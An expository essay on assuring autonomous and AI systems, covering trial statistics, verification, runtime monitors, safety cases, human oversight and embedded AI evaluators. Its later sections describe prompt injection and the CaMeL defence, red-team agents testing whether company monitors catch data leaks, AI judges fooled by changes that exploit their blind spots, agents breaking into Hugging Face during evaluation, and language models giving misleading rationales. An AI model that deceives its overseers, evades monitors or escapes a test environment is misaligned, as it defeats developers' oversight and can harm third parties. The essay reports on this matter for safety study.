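0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − p)^n)

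This method reaches 95% confidence after about 156,000 missions instead of 300,000. If the design evidence justified only 50% confidence, it would need about 294,000. It therefore helps most when the design evidence is already strong, and a manufacturer has an obvious incentive to believe that it is. The method assumed testing without failures until *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extended it to road tests in which some failures occur.

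Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for candid estimates over conservative ones, because cautious bounds can lead to worse decisions later. For example, a weapon with no failures in 300 trials has an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate, while one with 50 failures in 10,000 trials has an upper bound of about 0.6%. A commander who compared only the bounds would choose the second weapon, even if everything engineers knew about the designs suggested that the first was better.

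The records may also be too crude. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a hazard. If a log counts failures without distinguishing the two, an assessor can't be sure how many hazards the monitor missed. They find that even cautious use of such data can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. They also accept that treating decisions as independent is only an approximation, since a car that misjudges a cyclist at one moment will probably misjudge the same cyclist a tenth of a second later.

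### Simulation

A simulator can supply the missing trials quickly. If each drone mission lasts ten minutes, a thousand computers running in real time could simulate 300,000 missions in 50 hours. They could repeat those missions after every software update, which no test range could do.

Engineers can also concentrate simulations on dangerous situations. Suppose another car cuts in sharply ahead of a driverless car once every 10,000 miles, and the driverless car crashes in one of every 1,000 simulated cut-ins. The estimated rate of such crashes is 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or one per 10 million miles. Engineers can calculate this without simulating the uneventful driving in between. But the estimate depends on knowing how often cut-ins happen. If they are ten times as common in the city where the car will operate, the crash rate is ten times as high.

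A million simulated runs without a failure establish a low failure rate only inside the simulator. Uber's engineers had not designed the test car that killed Elaine Herzberg to expect pedestrians outside marked crossings. If they had also built a simulator in which everyone used the crossings, the car could have passed every run and still have killed her. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a British directive also known as JSP 936, warns that AI can respond to different features of synthetic data than a person would. This is a particular difficulty with images, because a rendered tank that looks perfect to an engineer may have an unnaturally smooth outline that a neural network uses to recognise it.

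Engineers usually check a simulator by recreating real tests in it and comparing the results. If the simulated car stops in 40 metres and the real one in 55, the simulator models the brakes or tyres incorrectly. Agreement on ordinary stops is weaker evidence that the simulator predicts a skid on black ice accurately, and engineers can seldom stage such a skid safely.

When a monitor brakes, real records don't include what would have happened otherwise, so analysts also have to simulate it, including how other drivers would have reacted. Salako and Muhammad caution that the result depends on the model and may not be definitive.

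### Proof

Formal verification proves that a mathematical description of a system has a stated property for every input in a given range. Tests cannot do this, because there are always untested values between the tested ones.

A small example shows how such a proof can work for a neural network. A controller has one input, *x*, between 0 and 1. It calculates u = max(0, x) and w = max(0, x − 0.5), and outputs b = u − w. The task is to prove that *b* never exceeds 0.8. Over the whole range, *u* is at most 1 and *w* is at least 0, so *b* is at most 1. That bound is too loose to prove this, so the verifier, the program that searches for a proof, splits the range of *x*.

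| Range of *x* | Largest *u* | Smallest *w* | Upper bound on *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The bound is below 0.8 in every part, so the property holds for every *x*. This method is hard to scale because halving the range of each input once gives 32 parts for a network with five inputs and more than a million for one with twenty. Practical verifiers calculate tighter bounds and split the ranges selectively, but still run out of time on many problems.

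An annual competition shows how far tools for verifying neural networks have advanced. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the problems the tools faced.

| Networks | Size | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | Correct advice across ranges of positions and speeds |
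| Safety checks for nine control tasks | 2 to 6 quantities describing the system | The limits hold in every state within set bounds |
| Image recognition (VGG-16) | 138 million parameters | Small changes to pixels do not change the label |
| Image recognition (transformers) | 2 or 3 layers | The same, with each pixel value changing by at most 1/255 |

One property in the aircraft set requires the network not to advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing, which is the kind of guarantee engineers care about. The image properties are much weaker, because the verifier checks one photograph at a time for changes of 1/255, which is one step of brightness and too small for a person to see. The transformers belong to the same family as language models but are tiny, and they label only about 60% of their test pictures correctly.

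Large networks appear in the set only because some of the questions about them are easy. One smaller image classifier, from a group trained to make proofs easier, labelled 83.5% of pictures correctly. The best verifier could prove for only 66.0% of the pictures that the label would stay correct if each pixel value changed by up to 2/255. It reached no answer within 1,000 seconds for another 6.6%.

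Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. In the main part of the competition, the winning tool settled 3,164 problems and had one answer marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. An early prototype had 955 such answers. Second place went to Vibecheck, which had no recorded errors and which its developers describe as "vibe-coded", meaning written by prompting an AI. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the verifier.

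Even a flawless proof applies only to the model of the world it uses. In one competition problem, a controller uses a camera to steer a taxiing aircraft. Nobody can write down a formula for every view of a taxiway, so researchers replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates the view from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. The proof covers every image that network can generate, but it doesn't cover puddles if the network never learned to generate them. In another problem, a small neural network approximates the physics of a four-rotor drone, so a proof that the controller is stable applies only to that approximation.

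Target identification is hard to verify because the property to be proved has no formal definition. An engineer can define "straight ahead and closing" with a few inequalities, but nobody has a formula for "school bus". Verifiers can show that a network gives a photograph of a bus the same label when the pixels change slightly, but not that it recognises buses.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance does not require any proof about a system's complex controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual design, called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, which may be a neural network or a person, normally runs the machine while a monitor tracks the machine's state. If a switching rule determines that the danger is too great, a simple backup controller takes over.

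The monitor must switch to the backup controller before the machine breaks its limit. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor must therefore calculate whether the backup could still keep the machine safe if it took over now.

Take a driverless supply truck approaching a stationary obstacle at speed *v*. Its backup controller does nothing but brake. The brakes take 0.5 seconds to act and then slow the truck by *a* metres per second every second. The monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, so it also has to allow for the distance the truck will cover before the next check. The monitor must switch to the backup when the remaining distance falls below

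0.5v + 0.1v + v²/2a

With invented but plausible values of *a*, 5 on a dry road and 2.5 on a wet one, the switching distances are as follows.

| Speed | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 16 m | 26 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 52 m | 92 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 108 m | 198 m |

On a dry road at 20 metres per second, the complex controller can take any action until the truck is 52 metres from the obstacle. If it has not braked by then, the backup stops the truck just in time. Engineers can check this rule completely and do not have to repeat the check when the complex controller is retrained, so runtime assurance remains valid after software updates that would undermine a statistical record. The guarantee fails if the monitor's model is wrong. If the monitor used the dry-road distance on a wet road, a truck travelling at 20 metres per second would still be moving at about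 14 metres per second when it reached the obstacle.

Using the wet-road distances all the time would be safer but would cause needless braking. On a dry road, the backup would take control 40 metres too early, even if the complex controller was about to brake normally. False alarms can also lead people to disable a system. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably switch off Auto-GCAS after a single false pull-up. Engineers must also decide when to hand control back. If the complex controller regains control as soon as the danger passes, it may immediately recreate the danger, and control of the truck will switch back and forth.

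Many machines cannot stop to stay safe, but a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in a circle known to be clear, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that avoids its neighbour. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for cases where the backup controller is too complex to prove safe in advance. The system checks the backup's plans during operation and accepts a new command only if it can find a safe escape plan from where that command would lead. Otherwise it follows the last escape plan it found safe. In simulations, groups of F-16s flown by neural networks provably avoided collisions, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

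Hobbs and colleagues do not recommend the method everywhere, because it adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for attackers. They say engineers should use a simple controller alone if it can do the whole job.

### DARPA's programmes

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced its Assured Autonomy programme in 2017 to combine proof, runtime monitors and safety cases for machines that learn. In a demonstration published in 2020, a team led by Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace added several different monitors to a system in which a neural network guided a taxiing aircraft. The system stayed safe even when the network was defective. The demonstration showed that the design can work, but did not measure how often an unforeseen defect would get past the monitors.

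Another DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution, used machine-learning software to fly a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. By DARPA's account, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, and the safety pilots aboard never had to take over during the dogfights. Even if the software had stayed the same, 21 flights without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below about 13% per flight. Most of the confidence in those flights therefore had to come from the safety pilots and the aircraft's built-in limits.

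A later programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, tries to combine neural networks with explicit rules that people can inspect. It also helped fund the research behind the 2026 verification competition.

### Why flying is easier to monitor than targeting

Enforcing an altitude limit is much simpler than flying the aircraft. A monitor can do it because instruments measure altitude directly, the aircraft's position five seconds ahead is predictable from physics, and climbing is almost always safe.

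A runtime monitor has no simpler way to check target identification. To catch a classifier that mistakes a bus for a tank, the monitor has to recognise buses, which is the task the classifier could not be trusted to do. Adding a second neural network helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each is wrong about 1% of vehicles. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about one vehicle in 10,000. If half of each network's errors are shared, both are wrong about one in 200, fifty times as many.

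*Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which extends runtime assurance from control to perception, recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor to reduce such shared errors. That works well for avoiding collisions, because a laser scanner can detect a solid object ahead, and a car should stop for it whatever it is. A weapon, however, has to identify the object before it can attack lawfully.

In many situations a weapon has a simple backup, which is to hold fire, but a ship's defences cannot safely do this when a missile is approaching. Monitors can also enforce measurable limits on a weapon, such as the edges of its search area, its flight time and a list of protected coordinates. These limits are useful, but they depend on accurate data. A monitor that relied on the outdated record for the school at Minab would have allowed the strike.

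### Safety cases

In a safety case for the supply truck, the claim might be that the truck will hit a stationary obstacle in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters on a depot's perimeter road, in dry weather and at up to 20 metres per second. The argument is that the truck can collide only if it detects the obstacle too late, switches too late, brakes too weakly or is driving in conditions the calculation does not cover.

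| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The sensors detect the obstacle before 52 m remain, with fewer than 1 failure in 2,000 | 6,000 test approaches without a late detection |
| The switching software follows the rule | Formal proof of the code |
| The brakes stop the truck within 50 m, with fewer than 1 failure in 2,000 | 6,000 test stops without an overrun |
| The truck does not drive in the rain or off the road | Tests of the rain sensor and the boundary system |

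If the proof and the lockouts are sound, the chance of a collision is at most 1/2,000 + 1/2,000, or one in 1,000, even if the failures are related. But each test result has only 95% confidence, so the total is guaranteed only 90% confidence.

Writing the argument down lets a critic find what is missing. The tests may have used cardboard boxes when the real obstacles are people in dark clothing. Brakes wear out, so 6,000 stops with new brakes may not show how well a truck stops in its third year. The claim covers only stationary obstacles, so it doesn't apply to someone who steps out 20 metres ahead.

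A safety case fails when people write it to justify a decision they have already made. An RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that those responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had left many of the hazards unresolved. Nobody with the power to act read the safety case carefully, though a careful reading could have revealed the danger.

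A safety case also goes out of date. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) recommends that makers of automated vehicles collect evidence from the field and revise the argument before it becomes invalid. For example, the truck's owner could record every emergency stop and investigate if stopping distances gradually rose from 45 metres to 48, even if that was still within the limit.

### The standards

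UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories, requires the maker of an autonomous product to produce a safety case. It lists many hazards and topics the case must address, and requires independent assessment and measurements in service. It does not set a pass mark, such as a number of miles driven, or prescribe a technology. This makes it suitable for new kinds of product, but two companies that conform to it can reach different levels of safety.

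Older car standards divide hazards by cause. Salako and Muhammad explain that ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning parts, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as designed but is not good enough. If Brimstone's radar were a car part, its inability to distinguish a bus from a pickup truck would fall under ISO 21448, because the radar had that limitation even when nothing was broken.

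The University of York's guidance on machine learning, AMLAS (2021), covers the part of the safety case that concerns a trained model. Developers work through six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, and training, verifying and deploying the model. At each stage they produce evidence and part of the argument. For the truck, the requirement to stop before an obstacle becomes a requirement to detect a person at 52 metres, and then a requirement for training pictures of people crouching or half hidden by crates. The guidance makes it harder to overlook a gap between the hazard and the data, but it cannot identify unusual situations that developers have failed to imagine.

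JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence calls its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely, applies similar ideas to the British armed forces. Teams must test a system throughout its operational design domain (the conditions it is meant for), including at the edges, and show that it behaves safely outside that domain. After an update, they must test old abilities as well as new ones, because retraining can cause a neural network to lose abilities it had learned. They must also analyse any difference between the test environment and the real one, and include risks specific to AI in the wider safety case.

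The directive allows teams to argue that an AI system is acceptable if it is no riskier than the people or equipment it replaces. It also requires them to do without AI where the uncertainty is too great, but leaves that judgment to them. Its cover note describes the rules as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist.

Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) warned that AI can create risks that are hard to quantify in a system's safety case, and that regulators cannot yet prescribe a solution without "architectural mitigation", meaning a design that limits the damage if the AI fails. A runtime monitor is one such design. So the regulator does not expect safety cases to rest only on test results for the AI.

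### Agents built on language models

Engineers can list a truck's few hazards, but people can ask an AI agent to do almost anything on a computer. The same action, such as deleting a folder, may be what one user wants but disastrous for another. Engineers have begun to adapt testing, proof, runtime monitoring and safety cases to agents, mostly by guaranteeing narrower properties than good behaviour.

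Counting error-free trials gives less assurance for AI agents than for drones. If an agent completes 10,000 varied tasks without a serious error, the 95% upper bound on its serious error rate is three per 10,000 tasks. At a million tasks a day, that rate would mean up to 300 serious errors daily. The trials are also not independent in the way the formula requires, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, and an attacker who finds one can exploit it repeatedly.

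Some agents also rewrite their own instructions and tools, which invalidates earlier tests. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent should keep such a change only after it passes a fresh comparison with the existing version and then a limited trial in real use. The statistics have to account for the number of attempts. If an agent proposes 100 worthless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about five will pass. One remedy is to allow a 2.5% chance of error for the first proposal and halve that allowance with each new proposal, so that the total never exceeds 5%.

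Developers often use another AI system to judge an agent's work, and that judge may overrate the very changes that exploit its blind spots. In the paper's simulations, a test that used the judge's scores unchecked accepted harmful changes, while one that first compared the scores with an independent reference could reject those changes. The simulations were simplified, and the paper presents its method as a procedure for adopting changes rather than a proof that agents are safe.

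Runtime assurance works for agents when a program can check whether an action breaks a limit. AgentSpec, which Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun introduced in 2025, lets users write rules that intercept an agent's action before it takes effect. A rule might require approval before the agent deletes anything outside a project folder. In their tests, such rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents. A $500 spending limit is equally easy to enforce, but it doesn't prevent the agent from wasting the $500. Agents also lack a universal equivalent of braking, so stopping one halfway through moving a database may do more damage than letting it finish.

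Proof can protect agents against prompt injection, a serious attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published a defence called CaMeL. A language model that sees only the user's request writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can refuse, for example, to send a contract to an address that appeared in a stranger's email. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The guarantee covers where data may go, but not whether the plan was sensible or whether the user asked for something harmful.

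Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched a safety case in 2025 for an agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak sensitive data. The evidence comes from testing whether the company's monitors catch versions of the agent that a team has built to attempt a leak. The company has to argue that the test attacks were as strong as the agent could manage, that the monitors will work at least as well in real use, and that its estimate of the remaining risk is cautious. The truck's safety case needs no claim like the first, because a truck does not adapt its behaviour to get around its safety measures. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were being evaluated at the time, so developers also have to show that the test itself is contained.

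## Human oversight, explanation and outside review as assurance

Most people cannot check a formal proof or a safety case themselves, so they have to rely on someone else, such as an operator with a stop button, an engineer who can explain the machine's output, or an inspector who has seen the evidence. Their involvement may make a system safer, but it can also make the system more acceptable without making it safer.

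An example with invented numbers shows the difference between assurance and reassurance. A citizen thinks there is a 70% chance that a system is safe, and then an inspector passes it. If the inspector passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, the citizen should now be about 92% confident. If the inspector passes 90% of unsafe systems as well, confidence should rise only to about 71%. The first inspection is assurance, because its result depends heavily on whether the system is safe. If the second also leaves the citizen feeling 92% sure, it has mostly provided reassurance. Reassurance can take little effort to produce. The West Point cadets followed an adviser more often when they read that it was well tested, although its advice was right or wrong at random.

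### Meaningful human control

Many governments agree that people should keep meaningful human control over weapons, but not on what that requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed a definition that engineers could design for. They adapted it from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under the influence of a potent drug may fail the first test, and someone whom others have brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process by which people decide and act, which gives two conditions:

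- **Tracking.** The people and the machine together must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans involved, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the facts had been different in a way that mattered, the system would have behaved differently.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

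A good record does not show that a system meets the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that distinguished photographs of wolves from those of huskies without error. It relied on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Brimstone's radar mode would have failed the tracking condition if used among civilians in Afghanistan. A commander attacks a vehicle because it carries fighters, but the radar would have responded in much the same way to a vehicle carrying children. The laser mode does better because the person watching can see a school bus and respond to it.

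The Libyan salvo is a harder case. If a bus had driven in among the tanks after launch, the missiles might have hit it. But the condition applies to the missiles together with the people who chose the place and time, and those people could respond to signs of civilians until they fired. Whether that was enough depends on how likely a bus was to appear during the flight. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say users may need to set a reasonable threshold for reliability, but they do not give one. Tracing is easier to establish. The RAF had kept the radar mode switched off for years because of the mode's limits, so it had people who understood what they were using and could answer for it.

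Other writers disagree about when a human must decide on an attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe one view that NATO's existing procedures for planning attacks are sufficient, and another that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Their own conditions do not require a person to approve each attack. Approval alone would not meet those conditions either, because a person who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on has very little control.

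This definition could make weapons safer, because a machine that tracks the right facts makes fewer mistakes, but it is less likely to make people accept them. Most Americans polled said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and a weapon could meet both of the definition's conditions without a human making that decision. A system under meaningful human control can also serve bad goals, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge.

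### Whether people can do the overseeing

Ben Green, a professor of public policy, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that the policies assume people can do this effectively, while the evidence suggests they mostly cannot. People follow wrong advice, overrule good advice and struggle to judge an algorithm's quality. Commenting in the Financial Times on the oversight of decisions to ban email accounts, Green said that overseers are "on a tight schedule", with many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

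Green's second objection is that requiring human oversight can reassure people about a faulty algorithm and make it look legitimate, so an agency may adopt one it would otherwise have had to reject. Green would make the agency justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its overseers can do their job. The public would then review the justification and evidence democratically before the agency could go ahead.

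A poor overseer can make a system worse. Suppose a machine is wrong in 5% of cases, and its overseer catches a third of those errors, about the share that participants caught in Holbrook and colleagues' laboratory. If the overseer also wrongly overrules 2% of the machine's correct outputs, oversight removes errors in 1.7% of all cases but adds them in 1.9%, so the pair does slightly worse than the machine alone. The more accurate the machine, the fewer of its correct outputs an overseer can reject before adding more errors than they remove. But if overruling a weapon means holding fire, a few needless refusals may be worth accepting to avoid striking one school.

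In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) is more concerned with what happens to the overseer after an accident. She compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, the moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

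One of Elish's cases is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. They made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over just after the sensors failed. The Uber crash in Tempe fits the same pattern, since prosecutors charged the employee behind the wheel and not the company.

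Zwald and colleagues' experiments seem to contradict Elish, because respondents blamed a drone's operator less when the drone was more autonomous. The two findings are compatible if blame depends on how much control the operator appears to have. An operator who visibly had no control may escape blame, while one who has formal authority to stop the machine but too little time or information to use it is in the worst position. Elish says in *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, a summary published by the University of Miami School of Law, that promoters of automation often promise that a human in the loop will always be able to overrule the machine. This promise makes people more willing to accept the system, but also more likely to blame the operator.

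Defenders of oversight can reply that these are arguments against bad oversight. The remedies are a lighter workload, more time and the authority to refuse. Central Command reportedly generated about 1,000 targets in the first day of the war against Iran. If a proper check took 30 minutes, an illustrative figure, checking every target would take 500 hours and require about 42 people, each working a 12-hour shift. Ten people working the same shift would have only about seven minutes per target. Extra staff would achieve little if officers expected to be penalized for delaying a strike.

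An organisation can also measure whether its overseers are paying attention. Many airports' X-ray machines insert fake images of weapons into the scans of passengers' bags. This keeps screeners alert to a threat they rarely meet, and the machines record how many of the images they miss. A targeting headquarters could similarly plant a few schools with outdated labels in its review queue, with a safeguard to stop any attack on them. The share that reviewers caught would be the kind of evidence Green wants.

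People who oversee an AI may dislike the methods that help them do it well. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made users think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by having them make their own decision first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

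### Explanations

An explanation might help an overseer by showing why a machine reached its answer. DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021 to help users understand AI systems and trust them appropriately. David Gunning and colleagues reviewed the results in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (2021). Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need the help. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, but the effort of interpreting them could make users perform worse.

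To test whether explanations calibrate users' trust, researchers have to compare how often people follow right advice with how often they follow wrong advice. The fact that users like explanations is not evidence of calibration. The table uses invented numbers for a task with two possible answers.

| Type of explanation | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Score if 80% of advice is right | Score if 40% is right |
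|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 68% | 64% |
| Persuasive | 80% | 50% | 74% | 62% |
| Informative | 80% | 30% | 78% | 74% |

A persuasive explanation makes people follow a machine's advice more often, whether the advice is right or wrong. It doesn't make them better at telling right advice from wrong. Their scores improve when the machine is usually right, so a trial under those conditions could make the explanation look successful. But they do worse than they would have without the explanation in conditions where the machine usually fails.

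Several experiments have found that explanations can make people trust a system without helping them judge whether it is right. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that people who were shown the workings of a simple model could predict its output better but were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested placebo explanations, which contained no information about how a diet program chose its recommendations. People trusted the program about as much as they did with real explanations, although the study had only 30 participants.

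Other experiments show that explanations can help people judge how much to trust a system. In a 2016 study, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained the husky program badly and showed its results to 27 graduate students familiar with machine learning. At first, 10 trusted it. After they saw which parts of each picture the program had used, only 3 did, and 25 mentioned snow as a possible factor, up from 12. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked people to solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations made people rely less on the AI's wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check.

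Explanations seem to help when checking an explanation is easier than doing the task again. If a targeting program highlighted the turret it had identified, an officer could see at once if the "turret" was a luggage rack. If the program reported only that the target was a tank, with 92% confidence, the officer would have nothing to check. An explanation can also be false about how a system reached its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues biased language models by giving them examples in which the correct option always came first. The models then tended to choose the first option and gave plausible reasons that did not mention its position.

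### Training and the gradual release of authority

Training can teach people when a machine is likely to fail. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) had 24 people manage a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Those who had experienced some of its failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, although the training did not eliminate the risk of following a wrong diagnosis. Such training may make people safer. It may also make them less willing to use the machine, because people in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments lost faith in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Instructors could reduce that effect by showing how often people fail at the same task.

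Another approach is to give the machine authority in stages. It may first run in the background while people make every decision, so engineers can compare its choices with the human ones. It may then act with approval, then under supervision, and finally alone in a small area. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' research were more willing to use an algorithm they could adjust, so leaving people some control in the early stages may also make a machine more acceptable.

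Staged release limits the harm from a fault that tests have missed. If a system completes *n* missions without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, so at that confidence level the expected number of failures in the next *n* missions is at most about three. An air force that began with 300 missions and doubled its total at each stage would pass 300,000 after ten doublings, and the same limit of about three expected failures would apply to each stage as long as no failures had occurred before it.

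Staged deployment works when each stage adds more of the same missions, but less well when each stage adds authority, because the machine then has a new task. An AI agent's record of reading 10,000 emails without incident is little evidence of how it will behave when it can send them.

The best evidence that graduated authority improves safety comes from young human drivers. Many countries and American states license them in stages, with early limits on night driving and passengers, and studies have generally found that this reduces crashes among the youngest drivers. Some of the benefit comes from keeping them off the road at dangerous times. Young drivers also improve with practice, whereas many machines improve only when engineers change them. There is no comparison group for driverless cars. Waymo and Cruise both went through California's staged permits, but only Waymo still operates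 robotaxis.

### Certification, incident reports and liability

A certificate is meant to show the public that someone independent has checked a machine, but its value depends on how independent the check was. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own staff. The aircraft had an automatic system, MCAS, that could push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

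Certification had led people to accept the aircraft even though it was not safe enough. The crashes also damaged other regulators' trust in the FAA. China grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and European regulators insisted on their own review before letting it return. The later checks were more demanding, and the aircraft flew again with a system that compared two sensors. The officers in Lushenko's study trusted regulated military AI more than unregulated AI, but they read nothing about how well the regulator worked, so their greater trust could have been either sensible or misplaced.

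Incident reporting lets engineers learn from failures at other organisations. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and other aviation staff, who can avoid some penalties by promptly reporting unintentional mistakes. Without this protection, fear of punishment would give them a reason to stay silent. An airline that encourages reports can look less safe than one that hides its mistakes because it will have more reports, so the public cannot judge safety from the number alone. A company can also conceal an incident, as Cruise did when it filed a false report, and regulators then need other records to discover it.

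Liability gives makers a financial reason to prevent accidents, and insurance ensures that victims are paid. Under a 2018 British law, if a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must normally compensate the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove that the software was defective. An insurer that expects to pay also has a reason to investigate how safe a car is and charge more to insure a dangerous one.

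These incentives are weaker for new AI systems and for weapons. Insurers base prices on past losses, but a new system has no record of them, and thousands of copies of one model could fail together. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers were seeking permission to exclude AI risks from the policies they sell to companies. In the United States, a military supplier can often avoid liability for a defective design. Under the 1988 Supreme Court decision *Boyle v. United Technologies*, the supplier is protected if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew of. This rule rewards disclosure but leaves the government to decide whether the weapon is safe enough.

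### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators of AI models used to work mostly on finished models, shortly before release, and under terms the companies set. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives several purposes for this work, including validating the company's safety claims and fostering trust in its safeguards. The terms of an evaluation could undermine both of these purposes. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Readers of a favourable review published on those terms cannot be sure that the company would have approved an unfavourable one.

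Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. A model can also cause harm while only the company's own staff are using it, and the risk then depends on the company's monitoring as well as on the model.

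In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have Anthropic equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

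OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out some of the terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes others.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Limits on publication |
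|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and research | Six staff with internal tools | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Versions of the model, and test and monitoring records, from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | The same, and Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
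| Transluce, at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests | The same, and nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
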